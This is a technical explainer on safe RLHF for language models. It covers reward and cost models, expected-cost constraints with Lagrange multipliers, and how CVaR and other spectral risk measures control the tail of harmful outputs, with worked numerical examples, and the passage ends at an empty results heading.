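# Stochastic dominance and spectral risk measures in safe RLHF: controlling the tail of harmful outcomes

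## Why safe RLHF limits average harm, and what an average hides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on human judgements of their answers. Safe RLHF is a version that trains a model to give helpful answers while keeping their average harm, as scored by a second network, below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

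Critics of safe RLHF object mainly to its use of an average. Average harm can fall while the worst answers become worse, and in a medical or legal setting the worst answers may be the ones that matter. Spectral risk measures and stochastic dominance offer stricter requirements. Spectral risk measures, which come from finance, give more weight to worse outcomes. The best known, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes. Stochastic dominance compares two whole distributions, and its first-order form requires one of them to be no worse than the other at every level. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies both tools to safe RLHF.

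### From preferences to a reward

Developers usually begin RLHF with a pre-trained language model and first train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model normally serves as the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy here is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces the response $y$ given the prompt $x$.

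Annotators then look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts such choices into scores. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

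Annotators choose a response about 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the other's, and about 88% of the time when it is two points higher. Developers fit the reward model, a neural network, by finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding five points to every reward for a prompt would not change the predicted choices. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which is not a problem as long as the score measures helpfulness.

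In the third stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a policy trained to maximise its score without a penalty ends up exploiting the model's errors and giving worse answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues both set it to 0.1.

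### A second score for harm

A single reward has to represent everything annotators care about, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer is helpful in the narrow sense but extremely harmful. Safe RLHF therefore asks annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Dai and colleagues found that this also made annotators agree with one another more often, at a rate of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

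BeaverTails is the public dataset for this kind of training. It is related to the Safe RLHF project, and Chittepu and colleagues still used it for their experiments in 2026. Its larger version contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The 16,851 prompts derive from red-teaming, in which people write questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators mark a question-answer pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to child abuse. By that standard, 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe". Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time but on which of two responses was more harmful only 60.91% of the time, so the data are more reliable for separating safe from unsafe answers than for comparing degrees of harm.

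The harm judgements train the cost model, a network that assigns each response a cost $c(x,y)$, where higher is worse. Its loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w\, c(x,y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, c(x,y_l))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response in the pair and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled "unsafe" and $-1$ for one labeled "safe".

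The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "better". Alone, it would leave costs without a zero, just as it does rewards, so the second part sets one. Dai and colleagues derive the second part by imagining a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. An unsafe response should be judged more harmful than this one, and a safe response less harmful. The Bradley-Terry probability of the correct judgment is $\sigma(s \cdot c)$ in both cases. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, whereas one with a cost of −2 adds about 2.13, so training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In Safe RLHF a positive cost therefore means "unsafe", and a limit on cost can be set relative to a fixed point.

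### The limit on expected cost and the multiplier

The requirement that Dai and colleagues first wrote down was a strict one: for every prompt and every response that the policy might give, the cost must not exceed 0. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a requirement on the expectation. Together with the KL penalty, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

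The expectation is over prompts from a prompt set and responses from the policy. Dai and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but it limits average harm. They set $\tau$ to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two.

Standard training algorithms maximize a single score and have no place for a side condition. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that converts the condition into a penalty:

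$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big).$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$, holding the other fixed. The policy learns to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while $\lambda$ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of recent costs and change $\ln \lambda$ by a small step size times $\lambda$ times the excess over the limit. They also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and the moderate ones still gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

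After three rounds of safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, human annotators judged 2.45% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. Some of the improvement came from new red-team prompts that the researchers added before the second and third rounds. The 2.45% figure does not measure how harmful the remaining harmful responses were.

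The clearest account of what the multiplier does to individual responses comes from a 2026 paper that uses the same constraint while leaving the model's weights alone. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA), show that for a given $\lambda$ the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

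The policy raises or lowers the reference probabilities according to an augmented reward, $r - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. As $\lambda$ rises, the expected cost of the best policy never increases, so a binary search can find the $\lambda$ at which the average cost just meets the limit. This requires that some policy can get strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). If the best policy already satisfies the limit at $\lambda = 0$, $\lambda$ stays at zero.

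Under this formula, the average cost could fall while the worst costs rise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the second has a reward 3 points higher and a cost 10 points higher. At $\lambda = 1$ the augmented reward favours the first response by 7. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it favours the second by 1, so training shifts probability toward the response with the higher cost. But $\lambda$ depends on the mean cost over all prompts. If the policy can achieve very low costs on many easy prompts, a low $\lambda$ is enough to keep the mean under the limit, and the augmented reward can then favour high-cost answers to the other prompts.

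This need not happen in practice. Where the reward model does not favour harmful answers, the same mechanism moves probability away from them. Ji and colleagues plotted the costs of Alpaca-7B's responses before and after Safe RLHF, and the whole distribution had shifted toward lower cost. Critics of the constraint need only show that it does not guarantee such a shift.

Papers from 2026 still use expected-cost constraints. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trains a vision-language model under separate budgets for the expected rates of harmful assistance and needless refusals. After each step, the multiplier changes in proportion to the gap between the scorer's mean and the budget, and no other feature of the scores affects the update. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat limits on expected cost as a special case of a broader framework,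 which they test on a language-model safety task. High-confidence variants add a statistical guarantee, but only for expected cost.

### The distribution behind the average

A policy's cost distribution is the distribution of the costs of its answers to prompts drawn at random from the prompt set. The costs vary because some prompts tend to lead to more harmful answers than others, and because the policy can give different answers to the same prompt.

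One can picture the distribution by lining up all the responses from the least costly to the most costly and drawing a bar above each one whose height is its cost. The tops of the bars form a curve that never falls from left to right. This curve is the quantile function $Q(q)$: the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed. $Q(0.5)$ is the median cost, and $Q(0.9)$ is the cost at which the worst 10% of responses begin. The tail is the right-hand end of the picture, for instance the last tenth or the last thousandth of the line. The average cost is the area under the curve,

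$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \int_0^1 Q(q)\, dq,$$

where any part of the curve below zero counts as negative area. Two curves can enclose the same area and have very different right-hand ends.

An invented example, which later comparisons will reuse, illustrates the point. Each policy in it has ten equally likely outcomes. The limit of −10 comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who imposed it on their Safe RLHF baseline after observing that their reference policy had an average cost of about 0.

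| | Reference policy | Candidate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of nine outcomes | 0 | −20 |
| Cost of the tenth outcome | 20 | 60 |
| Average cost | 2 | −12 |
| Share of outcomes with positive cost | 10% | 10% |
| Meets a limit of −10 on the average | No | Yes |

The candidate passes by a wide margin, even though the average cost of its worst tenth of responses is three times the reference policy's. Its curve lies 20 below the reference policy's over the first nine tenths of the line and 40 above it over the last tenth. The first difference lowers the overall average by 18 and the second raises it by 4, for a net reduction of 14. Counting unsafe responses would not reveal the problem either, because both policies produce exactly one in ten.

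During training, the multiplier $\lambda$ would move in the wrong direction for the candidate. Under Dai and colleagues' update rule, with a starting value of 1 and the step size of 0.04 from their later rounds, a policy with the reference policy's costs would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.62 in a single step. A policy with the candidate's costs would lower it to about 0.92. This would start to relax the penalty on harm even though the worst outcomes had become three times as costly.

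The example also shows that a change can lower the average cost a lot while barely improving safety. Under the cost model's loss, a response of cost $c$ is safe with probability $\sigma(-c)$, so a response at −10 is already safe with a probability above 0.9999. Lowering its cost to −20 makes almost no difference to safety, but it reduces the average as much as lowering another response's cost from 10 to 0, which takes that response from almost certainly unsafe to a 50% chance of being safe.

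### How much a bound on the mean guarantees

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, state the general point as a proposition. In their slightly different setting, they fine-tune a model on a new task and want it to keep its safe behaviour on a fixed set of safety examples. Let $Z$ be the nonnegative loss of safety on one example. For any bound $m$ on the mean, any threshold $t > m$ above which a loss is unacceptable, and any share $p$ with $p\,t < m$, some distribution of $Z$ has a mean of at most $m$ but still exceeds $t$ with probability $p$.

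To prove this, let $Z$ equal $t + \eta$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $\eta$ is positive. The mean is $p(t+\eta)$, and because $p\,t$ is strictly less than $m$, we can choose $\eta$ small enough to keep the mean at or below $m$. For example, with $m = 1$, $t = 9$ and $p = 0.1$, $Z$ can be 10, a bad failure, in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, and the average is still 1, which satisfies the bound.

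The condition $p\,t < m$ has a counterpart on the other side. Markov's inequality, an elementary result of probability theory, holds that for any nonnegative $Z$

$$P(Z \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{t}.$$

Outcomes at or above $t$ contribute at least $t \cdot P(Z \ge t)$ to the mean, and all other outcomes contribute at least zero. A bound on the mean of a nonnegative loss therefore limits how often large losses occur, but the two-point construction shows that this limit is no tighter than the one Markov's inequality gives.

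Limiting the average gives a fair amount of protection for some scores. Han's scorer returns the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request. If the mean of that score over the harmful prompts is at most 0.10, then at most 20% of the responses can score 0.5 or higher. But a score capped at 1 cannot show whether a harm is serious or catastrophic.

Safe RLHF's costs do not qualify, since the sign term deliberately drives safe responses below zero. The step in the argument that fails is "all other outcomes contribute at least zero". Suppose that a policy produces cost $K$ with probability $p$ and cost $-L$ otherwise. Its mean meets the limit $\tau$ whenever

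$$L \ge \frac{pK - \tau}{1-p}.$$

For $K = 60$, $p = 0.1$ and $\tau = -10$, any $L$ of about 17.8 or more satisfies the limit, and the candidate policy has $L = 20$. With $L = 80$, half of the policy's responses could have a cost of 60 and the policy would still pass. If costs have no lower bound, a limit on their mean allows failures of any size at any frequency below 100%.

A floor on the cost restores part of the guarantee. If no cost can fall below $-B$, then $C + B$ is nonnegative, and Markov's inequality gives $P(C \ge t) \le (\tau + B)/(t + B)$. With a floor of −20 and a limit of −10, at most 12.5% of responses can have a cost of 60 or more, so the candidate's 10% is close to the maximum. With a floor of −100, the bound rises to 56%. The theory behind LARA assumes bounded costs, but the cost model of Dai and colleagues ends in a plain linear layer, which has no floor. They added only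 a mild penalty on large scores in the second and third rounds.

Another simple fix would be to count every negative cost as zero before taking the average. The reference policy would then have a mean of 2 and the candidate a mean of 6, correctly ranking the candidate as more harmful. But the two-point construction still applies, because a limit of 2 on the new average would admit a policy that produces a cost of 2,000 once in every thousand responses.

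## Spectral risk measures: weighting the worst outcomes more

Spectral risk measures still average the costs, but they give a response more weight the higher its cost ranks among all the policy's responses. Acerbi (2001) introduced them in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* for investors who want a measure of loss that reflects their own aversion to risk. The family includes the plain average and CVaR, but not value at risk, the measure banks used most widely at the time.

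### VaR and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is a single point on the quantile curve, $\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = Q(\alpha)$. At level 0.9 it is the cost at which the worst 10% of responses begin, and it does not depend on how bad those responses are. In the running example, the VaR at level 0.9 is 0 for the reference policy and −20 for the candidate, because nine tenths of each policy's outcomes have that cost. A limit on VaR would favour the candidate, even if its worst outcome had a cost of 6,000 instead of 60.

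Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages everything beyond that point:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(q)\, dq.$$

At level 0.9, CVaR averages only the tenth outcome, so it is 20 for the reference policy and 60 for the candidate. At level 0.8, it averages the worst fifth, giving equal weight to the tenth outcome and an ordinary one, and it is 10 for the reference policy and 20 for the candidate.

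The names vary between papers. Acerbi calls the integral above "expected shortfall" and uses "CVaR" for the mean cost of all outcomes at or above the VaR. The two agree when costs vary continuously, but they can differ widely when many outcomes share one cost. At level 0.8 the reference policy's VaR is 0 and all its outcomes cost at least 0, so the second definition gives the average over all outcomes, 2. For the candidate it gives −12, and neither value isolates the tail. A cost model seldom gives two outputs exactly the same cost, so in safe RLHF the difference is mostly one of naming.

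Computing CVaR from the integral requires the quantile. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use it for returns, where low values are bad. For costs it becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{b}\left\{\, b + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)_+\big] \right\}, \qquad (z)_+ = \max(z,0).$$

The number $b$ is a trial threshold. A small increase in $b$ raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second in proportion to the share of costs above $b$. The sum stops falling when that share reaches $1-\alpha$, so the $b$ that minimizes it is the VaR. For the candidate at level 0.8, the sum is 60 at $b = -30$, reaches its minimum of 20 at $b = -20$, and is 30 at $b = 0$.

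The formula is useful in training because it contains only an expectation over individual costs, so an algorithm can estimate it from ordinary samples and adjust $b$ along with the model. A badly chosen $b$ can only overstate the CVaR, which makes the error conservative.

CVaR has another reading, as a worst case over reweighted outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi\, C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}, \;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

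Here $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. At level 0.9, no outcome may become more than ten times as likely. The worst $\xi$ for the candidate multiplies the tenth outcome's probability by ten and the others by zero, which gives 60 again.

This matters when the people who use a model ask different questions from those in the prompt set. Suppose that 1% of the test prompts concern self-harm and that the model is then deployed in an app where 8% do. If its CVaR at level 0.9 was below zero on the test prompts, its average cost in the app is also below zero, as long as no type of prompt has become more than ten times as common. A limit on the average cost does not guarantee this. Neither limit covers types of prompt missing from the test set, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

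### Coherence

Philippe Artzner and co-authors proposed in 1999 that a sensible risk measure should satisfy four axioms, and they called a measure that does so coherent. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2023), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the axioms for costs. In plain words:

- Monotonicity: if one cost is at least as high as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
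- Translation invariance: adding 5 to every cost adds 5 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR satisfies all of these except subadditivity. Suppose a user asks two questions, and each answer independently has a cost of 100 with probability 6% and 0 otherwise. The VaR of each answer at level 0.9 is 0, because more than 90% of answers have zero cost. But the chance that at least one of the two answers has a cost of 100 is 11.6%, so the VaR of the total is 100. A developer who checked the VaR of each answer separately would miss this risk. The CVaR of each answer is 60, and the CVaR of the total is 103.6, which is less than the sum of the two CVaRs, 120, as subadditivity requires.

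The reweighting formula explains why CVaR always passes. The risk of the total applies the same weights to both costs, chosen to make the total as bad as possible. Each separate risk uses the weights that are worst for its own cost, so the two separate risks add up to at least the risk of the total.

Subadditivity is a more natural requirement for a bank, whose losses add up in dollars, than for a language model. A cost in Safe RLHF is roughly the log-odds that an annotator would label the response unsafe, and the sum of two such scores does not measure the harm of receiving both responses. The axiom matters here mainly because it restricts the weights.

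### The general definition

A spectral risk measure has the form

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 Q(q)\, w(q)\, dq,$$

where the risk spectrum $w(q)$ is nonnegative, never falls as $q$ rises, and integrates to 1. Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if its weights meet these conditions. With a negative weight somewhere, making a response worse could lower the measured risk. If the weights did not integrate to 1, adding 5 to every cost would change the risk by some other amount.

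The condition that weights never fall comes from subadditivity. Acerbi considers two costs, $X$ and $Y$, with four possible outcomes each. They rank the outcomes in the same order, except that the two middle outcomes, which are equally likely, change places. If the lower of the two middle slices of the distribution has total weight $w_2$ and the upper one $w_3$, then

$$\rho_w(X+Y) - \rho_w(X) - \rho_w(Y) = (y_3 - y_2)(w_2 - w_3),$$

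where $y_2 < y_3$ are the two middle values of $Y$, and the gap between the middle values of $X$ is larger. If the weights fall, so that $w_2 > w_3$, the right-hand side is positive and the axiom fails. VaR is the extreme case, since it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ has the simplest spectrum after the mean: zero up to $\alpha$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$ from there on. Any other spectrum can be built from such steps. A curve that never falls is a staircase with many small steps, and a step that begins at $\alpha$ and continues to 1 is a CVaR spectrum on a smaller scale. Every spectral measure is therefore a mixture of CVaRs,

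$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\, \mu(d\alpha),$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over levels. Moghimi and Ku credit this result to Shigeo Kusuoka (2001). It follows that a policy whose CVaR is no higher than another's at any level scores no worse under any spectrum, which is the second-order dominance condition.

The mixture also shows how much of a spectral risk measure comes from averages over the tail alone. For the linear spectrum $w(q) = 2q$, the density of $\mu$ is $2(1-\alpha)$, so CVaRs at level 0.9 and above make up only 1% of the mixture. Although the weights rise all the way to the worst response, the other 99% of the mixture consists of averages over more than the worst 10% of responses.

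### The spectra in use

Chittepu and colleagues trained language models with six of these weightings and with a smoothed version of VaR, which they note is not a spectral measure. The table gives the formulas with the settings they used and applies them to the running example. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Wang row uses the standard form of the Wang spectrum.

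| Measure | $w(q)$ | Weight on worst 10% | Weight on worst 0.1% | Reference policy | Candidate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ | 10% | 0.10% | 2 | −12 |
| Linear | $2q$ | 19% | 0.20% | 3.8 | −4.8 |
| Power, $\lambda = 2$ | $(1+\lambda)\,q^{\lambda}$ | 27.1% | 0.30% | 5.42 | 1.68 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 3$ | $\dfrac{\lambda e^{\lambda q}}{e^{\lambda}-1}$ | 27.3% | 0.32% | 5.46 | 1.82 |
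| Wang, $\lambda = 0.7$ | $e^{\lambda \Phi^{-1}(q) - \lambda^2/2}$ | 28.0% | 0.84% | 5.61 | 2.43 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}$ for $q \ge \alpha$, else $0$ | 100% | 1.00% | 20 | 60 |

Only CVaR ranks the candidate as the more dangerous policy. The candidate's costs are 20 lower over nine tenths of the distribution and 40 higher over the worst tenth, so it scores worse only if the worst tenth receives more than a third of the total weight. The linear, power, exponential and Wang spectra are designed to emphasise bad outcomes, but none gives the worst tenth that much weight, so the candidate improves on all four measures despite tripling the cost of its worst outcomes.

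The ranking depends as much on the parameter as on the spectrum family. It reverses once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.85 for the power spectrum, 3.96 for the exponential and 0.85 for Wang. CVaR favours the candidate at any level below 0.7.

CVaR at 0.9 also does not protect against worse outcomes at the far end of the tail. Suppose a change in the policy raises the cost of the worst thousandth of responses by 1,000 but lowers the cost of the rest of the worst tenth by 20. If the same responses still make up the worst tenth, CVaR falls by 9.8. Because CVaR is an average over the tail, lower costs for some tail responses can offset higher costs for others, just as they can across all responses under the mean.

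### The Wang weight in RAD

The Wang spectrum comes from insurance, where Shaun Wang used it to set premiums. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, give the formula in the table. The RAD paper prints a different one:

$$w(q) = \frac{\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\lambda\big)}{1-\Phi(\lambda)}.$$

This weight function does not integrate to 1. If $q$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is a standard normal variable, and the numerator integrates to the probability that a second, independent standard normal variable is less than the first plus $\lambda$, which is $\Phi(\lambda/\sqrt{2})$. At $\lambda = 0.7$, this probability is 0.690 and the denominator is 0.242, so the total weight is about 2.85.

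The likely cause is confusion between a distortion function and a spectrum, which Moghimi and Ku note is the derivative of a distortion function. Wang's method transforms cumulative probabilities with a distortion function of the same form as the numerator above.

The experiments seem to have used the printed form. When Chittepu and colleagues compare their Wang model with the supervised fine-tuned one, the weighted difference in cost is 432.69 and the unweighted difference is 144.63, a ratio of 2.99. For the linear, power and exponential models, the ratio is between 0.98 and 1.04. The researchers say that their reported weighting is unnormalized and that a constant factor does not affect the results. A constant factor does not change the sign of a comparison, but it does matter in training, where RAD compares the weighted quantity with a fixed threshold.

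Dividing by 2.85 would not recover Wang's measure either, because the printed curve is much flatter. After rescaling, it gives the worst tenth of responses about 14% of the weight, which is half what the standard form gives and less than the linear spectrum's 19%. If the code matches the printed formula, the "Wang" variant was the mildest in the set apart from the plain mean.

### Choosing a spectrum

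Acerbi saw no financial reason to prefer one admissible spectrum over another and left the choice to the investor's attitude to risk. Chittepu and colleagues similarly say that a medical application may need near-zero tolerance for harmful outputs, while a general assistant can accept more. This still leaves developers without a way to convert "near-zero tolerance" into a number.

Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, tried to derive spectra from utility functions, which economists usually use to describe risk aversion. An exponential utility function led them to the exponential spectrum. With standard normal losses, the measure is 0.28 at $\lambda = 1$, 1.08 at 5 and 1.95 at 25. CVaR at level 0.9 is about 1.75 on the same losses, and RAD's setting of $\lambda = 3$ gives a value well below that. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean, which Dowd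 and colleagues considered strange because the mean ignores volatility. In safe RLHF this is convenient, because $\lambda = 0$ restores the usual constraint.

They also argued, incorrectly, that a higher $\lambda$ might lower the exponential measure for some distributions. Raising $\lambda$ moves weight from lower losses to higher ones, so the measure never falls. Their proof adds a constant to every loss, but this shifts the measure by the same amount for every $\lambda$, because the weights always integrate to 1.

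They had more trouble with power utility. When the coefficient of risk aversion $\gamma$ is below 1, their spectrum is $\gamma(1-q)^{\gamma-1}$, and a more risk-averse user puts less weight on the worst losses. This objection is sound, but it applies more to the link with utility than to the spectrum itself. Moghimi and Ku list the same curve as "proportional hazard" with the parameter inverted, so a larger value means more caution.

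Dowd and colleagues also report that this measure tends to zero as $\gamma$ does, but their numbers are wrong. For losses spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact value is $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.909 at $\gamma = 0.1$, where they report 0.514. At that setting, about 40% of the weight falls on the worst ten-thousandth of losses. Their calculation divided the distribution into 10,000 slices and probably missed most of that weight.

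Acerbi's estimator sorts the $N$ costs observed in sampled responses and weights the $i$-th in proportion to $w(i/N)$. He proved that it converges to the true value when the spectrum is bounded. The proportional-hazard and Wang spectra are unbounded, so his proof does not cover them. Even with a bounded spectrum, the estimate depends mainly on a few observations if most of the weight lies far out in the tail. A developer who chooses a very steep spectrum may therefore be unable to estimate the risk reliably from a modest sample.

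It seems easier to choose a spectrum by the trade-offs it permits than by a utility function. The ratio of the weights on two responses gives how much added cost on one would offset a one-point reduction on the other. With the exponential spectrum at $\lambda = 3$, one point of cost on the worst response counts about 20 times as much as one point on the best. This is less strict than it sounds, because the best responses are usually safe already, and any weight on them lets the policy lower its measured risk without making harmful responses safer.

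CVaR removes that weight but ignores everything below its level. If 30% of a model's responses are unsafe, CVaR at 0.9 ignores two thirds of them. A mixture of the mean and CVaR, which Moghimi and Ku include among their spectra, avoids this. With equal shares, the reference policy scores 11 and the candidate 24, and the candidate ranks as worse whenever the CVaR share is above about 26%. The mixture's two parameters set how much of the distribution counts as the tail and how much extra weight the tail gets, so they are easy to interpret.

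### Risk over many steps

Outside language modelling, researchers have applied spectral measures to tasks such as trading, where an agent makes a series of decisions. A static measure evaluates the total outcome of an episode. A dynamic measure re-evaluates risk at every step, adding the current cost to the risk of what may follow.

Static measures can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. In an example from Coache and colleagues, an agent moves up or down in each of two periods and tries to minimize the CVaR of its final cost at level 0.9. At the start, the best plan is to move up and then down, which has a CVaR of −0.7, compared with 0 for moving up twice. The second move, down, can lead to a cost of 2, but at the start the probability of this is 1%, so it makes up a tenth of the worst 10% of outcomes. Once the agent reaches the state from which that cost is possible, the cost fills the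 entire worst 10%. Moving down now has a CVaR of 2 and moving up still has a CVaR of 0, so the agent moves up instead.

Coache and colleagues avoid the problem by training with dynamic spectral measures. Moghimi and Ku prefer static ones, because dynamic measures are hard to interpret and a fixed level of caution at every step often makes the agent too conservative. They extend the Rockafellar-Uryasev approach from CVaR to any bounded spectrum by replacing the threshold $b$ with a function of the total return. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy with this function fixed and updating the function from the new distribution of returns. The policy also needs the return accumulated so far as an input, because a loss that is harmless after a good start can be disastrous after a bad one.

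In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku compared agents trained on the static CVaR of the worst 20% of outcomes with an existing method that applies CVaR separately at each step. One of their agents did about as well as the existing method on the worst 20% and earned a higher average return. This was one simulated market with five random seeds, but the step-by-step version was also more conservative in a second comparison, which used the exponential spectrum.

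Earlier researchers described another drawback of CVaR, which they called "blindness to success". An agent trained only on its worst outcomes gets no training signal to improve the good ones. This is less of a concern in safe RLHF, where the reward model scores helpfulness separately and the risk measure only limits harm.

The conflict between static and dynamic measures can arise even when a model gives a single answer to a single prompt, because the prompt can be treated as the first period. A very harmful answer to a rare question may make up only a small part of the worst tenth of answers across all prompts, and so barely affect the CVaR, even when it is the answer that a person asking that question is most likely to get.

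## Training language models on the average of their worst outcomes

To train a language model on CVaR, a developer has to work out how changing the model's parameters would affect the average of its worst outcomes. The basic method is to sample responses, keep the worst ones and update the model on those. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this method to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and called the result risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). They objected to Safe RLHF's limit on the average and to its need for two learned scores, since RA-RLHF needs only one.

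That one score is a reward, so the worst outcomes are the lowest ones. Let $p = 1-\alpha$ be the share of outcomes in the tail, so that level 0.9 corresponds to $p = 0.1$. RA-RLHF tries to maximize

$$T_p(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_p\big],$$

where $q_p$ is the reward that the lowest share $p$ of responses does not exceed. This is the CVaR of $-R$ with its sign reversed.

### Risk-averse RLHF step by step

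Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of $B$ prompts, with one response per prompt.
2. The reward model scores the $B$ responses.
3. The algorithm keeps the $B_0$ responses with the lowest scores.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, updates the policy on those responses, with a KL penalty toward the supervised fine-tuned model.

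Training on the worst responses from the start would risk the "blindness to success" mentioned earlier. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model fine-tuned on positive examples and phase in the risk level gradually. For the first $i_0$ iterations they keep the whole batch. After that, the number of responses falls along a straight line:

$$B_0 = \big\lceil B \cdot \max\big(p,\; 1 - K(i - i_0)\big)\big\rceil, \qquad K = \frac{1-p}{\lceil \rho M\rceil - i_0}.$$

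Here $i$ is the current iteration, $M$ is the total number of iterations, and $\rho$ is the fraction of training after which the schedule reaches its target. In the runs that compared different settings, the target was the worst 20% to 40% of responses, which is too large a share to count as rare. These runs set $\rho$ to 0.95, so the policy trained at the target risk level only for the last 5% of iterations.

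The selection step is also only an approximation to CVaR. For $B$ responses drawn from the current policy, the usual estimate of the gradient of the tail average is

$$\frac{1}{pB}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\hat q$ is the threshold observed in the batch. The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, so the update lowers the probability of responses below the threshold, and lowers it most for the worst ones.

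PPO instead compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, which in RA-RLHF learns from the same selected responses. Suppose three selected responses have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and the threshold is −1. The formula gives them factors of 0, −1 and −2. If the critic predicts their average, −2, PPO's factors are +1, 0 and −1, and the update makes the first response more likely even though it is among the worst in the batch.

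The critic also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that some prompts lead to low scores whatever the policy does. When the prompt largely determines the score, RA-RLHF is close to ordinary RLHF on a harder set of prompts. That is a sensible way to train, but it does not maximize CVaR exactly.

### Results on small models

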